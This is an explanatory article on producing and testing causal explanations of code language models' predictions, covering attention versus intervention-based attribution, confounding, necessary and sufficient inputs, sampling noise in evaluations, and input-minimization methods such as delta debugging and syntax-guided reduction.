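# Causal explanations of code language models' predictions: how to produce, test and use them

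## Code models and what makes an explanation causal

A code model is a neural network that takes source code or a programming request and outputs code, a label or a description. Programmers use them to complete functions, look for security flaws and review changes to a program. Practitioners and researchers often cannot say why a model produced a particular bit of code, according to *TokenScope* (2026), a paper on explaining code models piece by piece.

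An explanation is causal if it states what the output depended on in a way that someone can test by changing something. "The model flagged this function because of line 4" is causal, since it implies that a different line 4 could have led to a different verdict. An intervention is a deliberate change to one factor to see whether the prediction changes.

### What code models predict

Before a model processes code, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. A token may be a keyword, a bracket or a fragment of a longer name (a subword), so `total_price` might become `total`, `_` and `price`. A parser can arrange the same code as a syntax tree, which records how the pieces nest. For example, `return a + b` becomes a return node with a sum below it, and `a` and `b` below the sum. Most code models work on the flat sequence of tokens, but researchers often use the tree afterwards to group tokens into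 units that a programmer would recognise, such as loops or conditions.

Most current models do next-token prediction. Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, define a code model as a probability distribution P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. Take this unfinished function:

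```python
def area(width, height):
    return width *
```

A good model gives `height` a high probability. To write a whole function, the software appends the chosen token and runs the model again.

In masked prediction, the model fills a gap in the code using the code on both sides. CodeBERT, a 2020 model that much of the older research examined, was trained partly this way.

```python
for i in range(len(items)):
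    print(items[____])
```

Here the missing token is `i`. In classification, the model takes in a whole snippet and outputs a label:

```c
char buf[8];
strcpy(buf, user_input);
```

The right label is "vulnerable", because `strcpy` copies text without checking its length, and a long input will overrun the eight bytes.

### Why accuracy and attention do not answer the question

A model can score high accuracy on a test set for poor reasons. If the vulnerable functions in a dataset happen to be longer than the safe ones, a detector can score well by measuring length. A post by the Stanford AI Lab gives a clearer example, a small network that adds three numbers without error. It might add the first two and then the third, or it might do something else, and the sums would be the same either way. The post also reports networks with perfect test accuracy whose internal steps did not match the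 systematic method their designers had in mind.

Attention looks more promising, because it comes from inside the model. According to *CodeTD* (2026), all leading code models are versions of the transformer, which contains many attention heads. Each head computes a table of weights between 0 and 1, A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q and K are two transformed copies of the token representations and d is their width. Row i shows how heavily the head draws on every other token when it updates token i. Colouring the source code by these weights produces something that resembles an explanation, and *Explainable AI for Pre-Trained Code Models* (2022) treated attention as a reasonable way to explain CodeBERT and the related model GraphCodeBERT.

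Jain and Wallace (2019) had already tested that idea on ordinary text in *Attention is not Explanation*. They searched for different attention weights that would leave the output of recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, unchanged. One network scored a film review as negative (0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1) with much of its attention on the word "waste". The score was still 0.01 when they substituted weights centred on "was". They also deleted words one at a time and ranked them by how much the output changed. The agreement between this ranking and the attention ranking was between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the dataset, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

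A reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), argued that even if other weights would have done as well, this does not show that the model's actual weights explain nothing. This is fair, because one outcome can have several adequate explanations. The weak agreement between attention weights and the effects of deleting inputs is harder to dismiss. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) took a middle position, finding that attention is a noisy predictor of the importance of inputs.

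Work on transformers supports the middle position. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B, a large general-purpose model, falls on the marker that opens the sequence, which carries almost no content. A raw heat map would mostly highlight that marker. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, measured influence by removing parts of the input, then tested how well attention predicted the result. A plain average over all heads did badly for one of their models, Phi-3.5-mini. When they learned a separate weight for each head, from 32 removals on each of 2,000 examples, attention did about as well as methods that need dozens of fresh removals for every new case. Attention therefore contains information about influence, but learning to extract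 it took about 64,000 interventions. They tested text tasks such as question answering and summarization, not code.

*Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025) rejects attention-based explanations of code models because averaged weights do not reliably measure a token's importance. *Naturalness of Attention* (Saad and Sharma, 2023) found that in CodeBERT, attention weights alone captured syntax less well than a measure that also includes the size of the vectors being weighted. Attention can still help to flag likely errors. In *CodeTD*, weak attention links between the prompt and the generated code help to detect hallucinated code, and *Beyond Self-learned Attention* (2024) reports that CodeBERT put more weight on certain syntax tokens when its predictions were correct. Neither pattern establishes what caused the correct answers, because easy inputs could produce both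 the attention pattern and the success.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into levels. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match the levels to seeing, doing and imagining. Suppose a team suspects that buggy input makes its model complete code worse. The suspicion could mean any of these:

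| Level | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Are completions worse in files that contain bugs? | Records of past completions |
| Intervention | If someone adds bugs to files, do completions get worse on average? | Runs on files with and without the bugs, all else equal |
| Counterfactual | The model failed after this buggy line. Would it have succeeded without the bug? | A second run on the same file, with the bug repaired |

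If T is the presence of a bug and Y is the quality of the completion, the first level concerns P(Y | T) and the second concerns P(Y | do(T)), where "do" means that someone set T rather than just observed it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from a lower level almost always cannot answer questions at a higher level, however much data there is.

Palacio and colleagues use the buggy-code question to show why. If bugs in the input are associated with poor completions, the bugs may cause the poor completions. The influence may also run the other way. A wrong completion can't change the input that produced it, but a developer may accept it, and it then becomes part of the next prompt. A third factor, called a confounder, may also influence both.

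Function length is an obvious possible confounder. Suppose a model completes 90% of short functions correctly and 50% of long ones, whether or not they contain a bug. Long functions have more room for bugs, so suppose also that 80 of 100 buggy functions are long, compared with 20 of 100 clean ones. The model then completes 58 of the buggy functions correctly (40 long, 18 short) and 82 of the clean ones (10 long, 72 short). This 24-point gap is due entirely to length, and it disappears when long functions are compared with long ones and short with short. The adjustment formula generalizes this comparison.

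Palacio and colleagues report a real case of this kind in a version of GPT-2, a small model by today's standards. They compared the model's error on buggy code and on repaired code, using cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the actual code a low probability. The two sets of errors were 0.67 apart on a distance measure that is 0 for identical distributions. After adjustment, the average treatment effect (ATE), the mean change in the outcome from setting a factor to one value instead of another, was about −0.0002. Palacio and colleagues point to the number of subwords in each function as a possible confounder, since it correlated with the error at about 0.87. Some of the drop from 0.67 to nearly nothing may come from the change of measure, because the first figure compares whole distributions and the second compares means, and two distributions can share a mean while differing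 a good deal in shape.

### Necessary and sufficient inputs

"This line caused the prediction" can mean two things. A sufficient input is a part of the input that keeps the prediction unchanged when everything else is gone. A necessary input is a part whose removal or replacement changes the prediction. Consider a function with two separate flaws:

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16], tag[8];
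    strcpy(buf, name);
    sprintf(tag, "%s", name);
}
```

Both calls write a name of unknown length into a small buffer. Suppose a detector outputs these scores (invented for illustration) and flags anything above 0.5:

| Input to the detector | Score for "vulnerable" |
|---|---|
| Whole function | 0.97 |
| Only the `strcpy` line | 0.94 |
| Only the `sprintf` line | 0.93 |
| Function without the `strcpy` line | 0.95 |
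| Function without the `sprintf` line | 0.96 |
| Function without either | 0.08 |

Each line is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary, but the pair is. Someone who deleted one line at a time and checked whether the label changed would wrongly conclude that neither line mattered.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle would have broken even if one of them had not thrown. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that experiments on the components of neural networks miss redundant causes for the same reason. Mueller adds that the effects of such causes often add up in large language models, so removing one still has a measurable effect. In the table, removing one line causes a drop of 0.01 or 0.02, but removing both causes a drop of 0.89, far more than the single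 deletions would suggest.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity precisely. Let f(x) be the model's output on input x, and let f_S(x) be its average output when the part S stays fixed and random material replaces the rest. S is sufficient to within ε if f_S(x) is within ε of f(x). S is necessary to within ε if replacing S with random material brings the average output to within ε of the baseline, which is the average output when random material replaces the whole input. Suppose ε is 0.05, the baseline is 0.08, and we delete code instead of replacing it with random material. The `strcpy` line is then sufficient, because keeping only that line gives an output of 0.94, compared with 0.97 for the full input. It is not necessary, because deleting it still gives 0.95, far above the baseline. This definition of necessity is usually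 harder to meet than one that only requires the label to flip. Both results also depend on what replaces the removed code.

An input can also be necessary without being sufficient. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy model that outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. With all three features set to 1, the sum is 0.6. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.2 and flips the output, so x₁ is necessary. It is not sufficient, because on its own it contributes only 0.4. In logic, if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x, but *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that this rule does not hold for causes.

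The distinction affects LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, which score each part of the input for its contribution to the prediction. Mothilal and colleagues found that, on models of income and credit data, the features these methods ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

A local explanation covers a single prediction, as in the detector example, and a global explanation describes a model's behaviour over a dataset, as the GPT-2 result does. Neither can replace the other. Suppose that adding a bug turns 10 of 100 completions from right to wrong and another 10 from wrong to right. The ATE is zero, yet the bug changed the outcome for 20 functions. So a developer can be right that a bug ruined a particular completion even when the ATE is near zero. A developer deciding whether to accept a suggestion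 needs a local explanation, while a global one is more useful to a team choosing between models or deciding whether to clean up its code first.

### A subject that can be run twice

The counterfactual level can be tested directly in a code model but not in medicine, where a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. A code model's weights stay fixed between runs, so anyone can submit a function, repair one line and submit it again. Even supplying an ordinary input counts as an intervention, according to the Stanford AI Lab post. Mueller makes the same point about the inside of a network, where experimenters control every connection. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) overwrote internal values in ten open code models, partly by activation patching (copying values from one run into another).

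This removes much of the guesswork that causal inference normally involves, but not all of it. Many models pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two runs on identical input can differ. The experimenter has to compare the probabilities themselves, fix the random choices or average over many runs. A company that offers its model only over the internet may let users change only the prompt. Other questions are about training, such as whether the model would do better if its training code had contained no comments. Answering them by experiment means training another model, and Palacio and colleagues consider it impractical to train hundreds of models to test various treatments. Researchers therefore use existing data for such questions, which means they have to account for confounders again.

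Full access to a model is not enough to produce a useful explanation either. The Stanford AI Lab post describes the paradox that a neural network is in one sense easy to explain, because it is a closed system in which every operation can be inspected. But for a model with several billion weights, a trace of the arithmetic would contain billions of steps per token and no buffers or variable names. It would not help a programmer judge whether the detector will also catch the next unsafe copy. A usable explanation has to be short and refer to things in the code, so it must leave out almost everything, and what it leaves out can matter. For example, "The model flagged `greet` because of `strcpy`" is true but incomplete, and a programmer who fixes only that line will see the same warning again.

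## Choosing the outcome, the unit of input and the change

The `greet` example involved three choices: the detector's score as the outcome, a line as the unit of input, and deletion as the change. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) similarly describes a large family of explanation methods by how they remove part of the input, which model behaviour they measure and how they summarize the results.

### The outcome

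The predicted label is the easiest outcome to collect, but it doesn't show changes in the model's score that stay on one side of the threshold. If a detector flags code that scores above 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label, but a much larger fall from 0.97 to 0.55 does not.

For a model that writes code, the nearest equivalent to a score is the probability of one token. This suits a question about a single choice, such as an operator or a function name. But it doesn't account for the code the model would write afterwards, and it can drop for trivial reasons. If the model starts to prefer `result` to `total` as a variable name, the probability of `total` drops even though the program does the same thing. *TokenScope* addresses the first problem by letting users swap one generated token for another and have the model continue from there.

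To cover a whole completion, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average the log-probabilities of its tokens:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here y is the original completion, ℓ is its length in tokens and x is the changed prompt. The model scores the original completion again instead of generating a new one. Suppose the completion has four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, and removing a comment from the prompt cuts the last one to 0.05. The average log-probability falls from −0.28 to −0.86. In a completion of 100 tokens, the same tenfold cut would lower the average by only 0.02, so the effect on one decisive token can be hard to detect in a long function. The measure also penalizes a correct program that differs from the original.

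The rate at which samples pass a set of tests is closer to what developers care about, but it doesn't measure style or anything else the tests don't check, and it needs many samples. It can also be too coarse. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, systems in which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. The agents had to find the files relevant to a reported problem. An intervention had room to change the outcome in 98.6% of 499 tasks when the outcome was the share of the right files found, but in 73.2% when it was success or failure.

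### "Why this call and not that one?"

Explaining why a model chose one output instead of another requires measuring both. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". A standard attribution method put most weight on "from", which helps determine the grammar of the next word. When they asked why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying", "dog" stood out, and when the alternative was "walking", "stop" stood out.

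The same thing happens with code. Suppose a model is completing this function:

```python
# checksum for the legacy cache
def digest(data):
    return hashlib.
```

The probabilities below are invented, and each function name is treated as one token.

| Prompt | P(`md5`) | P(`sha256`) | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| `digest` renamed to `f` | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
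| Comment deleted | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 |

The function name matters most in explaining why the model predicts `md5`, because renaming the function lowers the probability of `md5` by 40 percentage points. But the name has no effect on the model's preference for `md5` over `sha256`, which is due entirely to the comment. A developer worried about weak hashing wants an explanation of that preference.

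Real failures do not always contain such a clear pair. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first token where a model went wrong and an alternative that would lead it back to a correct answer. They also required the model to rate the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the alternative. Only 19.6% of 270 coding failures by a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, met these conditions. The conditions were strict, and a stronger model might recover more often, but many wrong programs probably have no single token that caused the failure.

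### The unit

*TokenScope* can group its measurements by token, expression, statement, line or block. Tokens give the most detail, but deleting one often leaves code that does not parse. Removing a whole statement from the syntax tree usually avoids this. Lines are familiar to developers, but deleting the first line of a loop leaves the body without its header. For a written request the natural unit is a sentence, and for an agent it may be a file.

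Smaller units also require more model runs. Testing each line of a 300-line file separately takes 300 runs, plus one for the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues start with large units and subdivide only the influential ones. With 20 blocks of 15 lines, this takes 20 runs for the blocks and 30 for the lines in the top two, or 50 runs plus the original. This shortcut can fail when causes are redundant. If the two unsafe calls in `greet` were in different blocks, deleting either block would barely lower the score, and the search might subdivide the wrong ones.

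### The change

Deleting part of the input shows whether the output depends on it, but the output may change because the deletion broke the code rather than because the information is missing. Masking removes the part and puts a neutral marker in its place. This suits models such as CodeBERT, which was trained with such markers, and makes less sense for models that weren't. Replacement compares the original with a specific alternative, so the result depends on which alternative is chosen. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) uses a masked language model to propose plausible replacement tokens.

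A meaning-preserving rewrite changes the text of a program but not its behaviour. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) lists the common kinds: renaming identifiers, inserting statements that never run, substituting equivalent statements, reordering unrelated ones and deleting comments. If a vulnerability detector changes its verdict after such a rewrite, it was relying on something other than what the code does. This conclusion holds only if the rewrite preserves behaviour. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reports a manual check of 39 published transformations, 23 of which changed what the code did. Running the program's tests before and after each rewrite would catch some of these errors.

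What a result can show depends on the combination of outcome, unit of input and change. Testing whether a line was necessary or sufficient for a verdict requires only the model's labels. Removing a sentence from a prompt and rescoring the old completion shows whether the sentence made that completion more likely, which requires probabilities. Removing the same sentence and running tests on new completions shows whether it made the code correct more often, which requires only generated text. The last two results can disagree, because a sentence may make a particular wrong answer more likely.

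### Sampling noise

Suppose a model completes a function 20 times with its docstring (the description at the top of a Python function) and 20 times without it. The tests pass for 14 of the completions with the docstring and 6 of those without it, so the estimated effect is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/20 + 0.3 × 0.7/20) ≈ 0.145, which gives an approximate 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) of 0.12 to 0.68. The docstring very probably helps on this function, but the benefit could be modest or very large.

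Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals of this type are unreliable for small samples. Even with 100 data points, their simulated 95% intervals for a single success rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is more reliable near 0 and 1. Combining Wilson intervals for the two pass rates here gives an interval of about 0.09 to 0.62, so the conclusion still holds.

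With 80 completions on each side and the same pass rates, the simple formula gives an interval of 0.26 to 0.54. Quadrupling the number of samples halves the interval's width. These results cover only one function, so a team that wants to know whether docstrings help in general needs to test many functions.

Now suppose the 20 completions on each side come from 20 different functions, each tried once with its docstring and once without. Six functions pass both times, eight pass only with the docstring and six fail both times. The pass rates are still 14 and 6 out of 20, but we can now calculate a difference for each function, which is 1 for eight of them and 0 for twelve. The standard error is √((0.4 − 0.4²)/20), or about 0.11, and the interval narrows to 0.19 to 0.61. With 80 functions in the same proportions, it would be 0.29 to 0.51. Pairing helps because some functions are easy or hard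 with or without the docstring, and that variation cancels out in the differences.

Running each function several times reduces the noise further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates how far apart two models must score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to differ significantly. The gap is 11 percentage points with neither pairing nor averaging over repeated answers, 8 with one of them, and 2 to 4 with both. However, four runs on each of 20 functions should not be treated as 80 independent observations. Standard errors that account for this dependence can be more than three times as large as naive ones (*evalci*, 2026).

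*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most probable token, doesn't remove all the noise for agents. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the text was identical for 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording, and only one run fixed the bug. Rounding and the way servers batch requests are enough to cause such differences. The setting can also change the quantity of interest. One agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at 0.

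### Closed models

Many companies return only the text a model generates. Some also return log-probabilities, but this depends on the model and its settings. Microsoft's documentation lists log-probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes a similar restriction for the GPT-5 series, but a user in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* obtained log-probabilities from those two models with reasoning switched off. An interface that returns log-probabilities only for newly generated tokens still cannot rescore an old completion.

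Someone who can see only a model's text output can still delete, replace or rewrite parts of the prompt and measure pass rates. They can also answer contrastive questions by sampling. If 60 of 100 samples call `md5` and 30 call `sha256`, the counts estimate the ratio of the two probabilities. Another option is to score how similar each new output is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some similarity scores led to nearly the same attributions as log-probabilities, but they tested this on summarization and question answering. Similarity is riskier for code, where `i < n` and `i <= n` look almost alike but only one of them may stay inside the array. Methods that read or overwrite internal activations require more than text access.

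### Agents that change many files

An agent doesn't produce a single completion to score, and every run has to start from a fresh copy of the repository, or edits from one run become part of the next run's input. Whole files are the most practical unit of input. Many repositories contain a context file, such as `AGENTS.md`, that gives agents instructions. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four agents with and without these files and found no significant change in the share of tasks solved, but costs rose by over 20% on average.

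*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on success in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. Most tasks either always passed or always failed, so there was little room for context files to change the success rate. In one repository, the context file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67 and finished in about a quarter less time. Five tasks are too few to establish that the file caused these differences, but an experiment that recorded only passes and failures would have missed them.

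Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also concludes that repeating runs barely helps, but in the simulation behind this advice, going from 3 to 10 repeats with 17 tasks raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. This fits Wang's finding that averaging is worthwhile. More tasks are still the only way to learn whether the effect holds beyond the tasks tested.

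Single steps are much harder to assess. He et al. rebuilt runs up to a chosen step, let the agent continue from there eight times, and compared the average result with the average from an earlier starting point. None of the 190 estimated effects remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Showing a language model the full record and asking which step was decisive takes less compute, but it doesn't involve changing anything in the run. When the model could see the steps after the one it was assessing, it chose a later step as decisive in 59 of 70 cases.

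### Matching a question to a method

Every row below except the one on internal components has a version that works with text or labels alone. For agents, the practical choices are to change the request, the surrounding files or their wording, and then compare whole runs.

| Question | Outcome | Method | Minimum access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which lines are enough to trigger this warning? | Label | Delta debugging: delete code for as long as the warning stays | Labels |
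| What edit would have reversed the verdict? | Label | Counterfactual search with plausible replacements | Labels |
| Does the detector depend on variable names? | Label | Rename variables and compare verdicts | Labels |
| Which parts of the prompt shaped this function? | Mean log-probability, or similarity to the original | Remove parts singly, or in combinations to compute Shapley values | Probabilities; text for similarity |
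| Why this call and not that one? | Log of the probability ratio, or counts of each call | Change parts of the prompt and compare both calls | Probabilities; text for counts |
| Do docstrings help on our code? | Pass rate | Paired runs on many functions, with and without docstrings | Text |
| Which internal component carried the information? | Difference between two tokens' scores | Activation patching | Weights |
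| Does this context file help our agent? | Tests passed, time and cost | Paired runs from clean copies of the repository | Text and control of the files |

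## Removing code until the prediction changes

A programmer whose 60-line function triggers a vulnerability warning will probably want to know which lines are responsible. One way to find out is to keep deleting code as long as the warning remains. The code that is left is a sufficient input, and for many models it is very short. The procedure comes from debugging, where programmers use it to shorten inputs that crash a program.

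### Delta debugging

In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) started with a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed. Their program deleted parts of the page and checked each time whether the browser still crashed. After 57 tests it had cut 896 lines of HTML to a single tag, `<SELECT>`. The same algorithm can explain a code model's prediction by deleting parts of the input code and checking each time whether the prediction stays the same.

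The algorithm, ddmin, needs an input made of units (characters, tokens or lines) and a yes-or-no test, which here is whether the model still makes the same prediction. It begins with n = 2 and works as follows:

1. Split the current input into n parts of about equal size.
2. Test each part on its own. If one keeps the prediction, discard everything else and return to step 1 with n = 2.
3. If none does, test each complement, which is the input without one of the parts. If a complement keeps the prediction, discard the missing part and return to step 1 with n − 1 parts, but never fewer than two.
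4. If no complement works either, double n (up to the number of units) and return to step 1. If every part is already a single unit, stop.

The result is 1-minimal, which means that removing any single unit changes the prediction. Consider eight lines of C:

```c
1  int count = 0;
2  log_start();
3  char buf[8];
4  count++;
5  log_user(id);
6  strcpy(buf, name);
7  save(count);
8  log_end();
```

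Suppose an invented detector flags this code whenever lines 3 and 6 are both present. The search then runs like this, with semicolons between separate tests and repeated tests left out:

| Parts | Lines tested | Still flagged? | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1–4; 5–8 | No | Split into four |
| 4 | 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | No | Try complements |
| 4 | 3–8 | Yes | Drop lines 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | No | Try the next complement |
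| 3 | 3–6 | Yes | Drop lines 7 and 8 |
| 4 | 3; 4; 5; 6 | No | Try complements |
| 4 | 4–6 | No | Try the next complement |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | Yes | Drop line 4 |
| 3 | 3, 6 | Yes | Drop line 5 and stop |

This takes 16 tests. Deleting the lines one at a time would have taken eight, plus two to confirm the result, so ddmin doesn't save tests on short inputs. It does when the input is long and most of it is irrelevant. Zeller gives the number of tests for n units as log₂ n in the best case and n² + 3n in the worst. For 1,024 lines, that is 10 tests in the best case and just over a million in the worst.

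Zeller and Hildebrandt also require that the empty input not produce the failure. This requirement is easy to overlook when a model has only two labels. If a detector labels an empty function "vulnerable", every flagged function can shrink to nothing, and the result gives no information about the code. Checking the model's prediction for an empty function first reveals this problem.

### How far programs shrink

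Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, applied ddmin to code models in a tool called SIVAND. One of their examples uses Code2Vec, a 2019 model that predicts the name of a Java method from its contents:

```java
@Override
public void onCreate(Bundle savedInstanceState){
  super.onCreate(savedInstanceState);
  setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails);
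}
```

The name in the header is the answer, so the model has to work from the rest. It correctly predicted `onCreate`. An Android programmer could point to several clues: the call to `super.onCreate`, which usually sits inside a method of the same name, the parameter `savedInstanceState` and the call to `setContentView`. SIVAND deleted characters for as long as the prediction stayed the same and the code still parsed:

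| Step | Remaining code | Score for `onCreate` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole method | 1.0 |
| 7 | `void onCreate(Bundle savceState) { super.onCreate(snceState); setContentView(s); }` | 1.0 |
| 10 | `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snceState); setContentView(s); }` | 0.99 |
| 13 | `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snte); View(s); }` | 0.98 |
| 15 | `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snte);(s); }` | 0.62 |
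| 18 | `id onCreate(Bu save) { s.onCreate(snte);; }` | 0.46 |
| 27 | `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate(e); }` | 0.86 |
| 29 | `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` | 0.79 |

By the end, the only recognisable clue is the call to another method named `onCreate`. Rabin and colleagues conclude that the model needed neither the Android clues nor the word `super`. This is true of the label, but the score is harder to interpret. It fell from 0.98 to 0.62 when `View`, the last trace of `setContentView`, disappeared, and later rose from 0.46 to 0.86 as more code was removed. Some of these swings may have happened because the code looked odd, not because information was lost.

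They ran the same search, mostly token by token, on two tasks. In the second, variable misuse, the model has to find where a programmer used the wrong variable and pick the right one.

| Task | Model | Removable tokens deleted, on average | Candidates tried per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method naming (Java) | Code2Vec | 62.4% | 351 |
| Method naming (Java) | Code2Seq | 61.2% | 355 |
| Variable misuse (Python) | Recurrent network | 93.6% | 237 |
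| Variable misuse (Python) | Transformer | 89.4% | 241 |

The figures near 90% cover only tokens other than variable names. In the variable-misuse task, every variable name had to stay because each one was a possible answer. Measured on whole programs, the reduced versions were two to five times shorter than the originals.

The programs averaged about 80 tokens, and the 240 to 355 candidates were far fewer than the 6,000-plus tests the worst-case formula gives for that length. In method naming, only about 37 of the 350 candidates parsed, and SIVAND discarded the rest before querying the model. A search still took one to two minutes, compared with three or four seconds for variable misuse, largely because of the parsing. Someone explaining a model that they query over the internet, with no parser to filter the candidates, can expect to pay for a few hundred calls per prediction.

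In one variable-misuse example, two models made the same prediction from different parts of the code. A function passed `mtime` to a call where `name` belonged, before `mtime` was assigned a value. The reduced program for the recurrent network mainly kept the faulty call. The reduced program for the transformer kept the later assignment to `mtime`, which looks out of place after the variable has already been used. A human reviewer might mention either clue, but could not find the bug from the reduced programs that were enough for the models.

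Inputs shrank about as much for wrong predictions as for right ones, by 64.8% and 62.9% on average. A developer therefore can't use the length of the minimal input to judge whether a prediction is correct.

Rabin and colleagues also point out that the method works poorly when a model relies on a property of the whole input, such as the number of lines. A detector that flags long functions would stop flagging a function once enough lines were deleted, and the lines that happened to remain would look like the cause.

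### Is the vulnerability still there?

A minimal input shows which code was enough for the model to make its prediction, but someone still has to judge whether that code was a good reason for it. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) automated this judgement for vulnerability detection in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*. They shrank each function that a detector had correctly flagged, then checked whether the minimal version still contained the vulnerability.

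A candidate passed their test if it compiled, the model flagged it, and it contained either the original bug or no bug. The last condition matters because deleting code can create a new bug, and flagging that bug would be correct. They used Infer, a program that analyses code without running it, to look for bugs. Where Infer disagreed with the dataset, they compared line numbers instead.

In one example, a function allocates room for ten characters and copies eleven into it. The minimal version kept both declarations and an empty loop but dropped the copying statement. The detector still classified it as buggy, although it could no longer overflow.

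Ordinary recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a detector flags. Signal-aware recall counts a flagged function only if its minimal version still contains the bug:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

signal-aware recall = TP′ / (TP + FN)

Recall is TP/(TP + FN) and signal-aware recall is TP′/(TP + FN), where TP is the number of vulnerable functions flagged, FN is the number missed, and TP′ is the number flagged that still contain the bug after shrinking. Out of every 1,000 vulnerable functions in s-bAbI, a set of small artificial C programs, one detector flagged 954. After shrinking, 584 of these still contained the bug and the other 370 did not. Recall was therefore 95.4% and signal-aware recall 58.4%.

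Suneja and colleagues tested three kinds of neural network on three datasets:

| Dataset | Recall | Signal-aware recall | Flagged functions whose bug survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (artificial) | 95–99.7% | 58–63% | 61–63% |
| Juliet (artificial) | 99–99.9% | 76–77% | 77% |
| Functions from GitHub projects | 55–70% | 46–61% | 84–87% |

The headline result, a fall from the high 90s to below 60, occurred for two of the three networks on s-bAbI. The detectors found far fewer bugs in the real code from GitHub, but when they did find one, the minimal version of the function usually still contained it. On the two artificial datasets, the three networks flagged nearly the same functions despite being very different, and the bug survived in nearly the same ones. Suneja and colleagues suspect that all three had learned the same quirks of the generated code.

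The paper describes signal-aware recall as an upper bound, because a 1-minimal version may contain the bug when an even smaller version would not. The measure probably also overstates the models' performance because the searches removed only 39% to 46% of each function on average. The minimal versions were still more than half as long as the originals, so they would often have included the buggy line by chance. About one in eight functions from Juliet and GitHub did not shrink at all, mostly because they would not compile on the test machine.

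The measure can also be too harsh when causes are redundant, as in `greet`. If a detector responds both to a bug and to some harmless habit of the same programmer, the search may keep the habit and delete the bug, although the bug alone would have been enough to produce the warning. The deletion shows that the detector can produce the warning without the bug, but not whether it responds to the bug. Finding out would take a further test, such as repairing the bug in the full function and checking whether the warning goes away.

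### Cutting along the syntax tree

Most of SIVAND's candidates for method naming were wasted because they did not parse. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) replaced ddmin with Perses, a reducer that works on the syntax tree. Perses deletes a node and everything below it, such as an entire `if` block, if the grammar allows the deletion and the prediction stays the same. It repeats this until it cannot delete any single node. All of its candidates are valid code, compared with only about 10% of ddmin's.

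On 350 Java methods, Perses removed about 20% more tokens than ddmin and took 70% fewer steps. For methods of around 100 lines, the average time was 17 minutes with ddmin and 8 with Perses. These times exclude loading the model. The Perses version loaded it at every step and ddmin loaded it only once, so a user of that setup would have saved less time.

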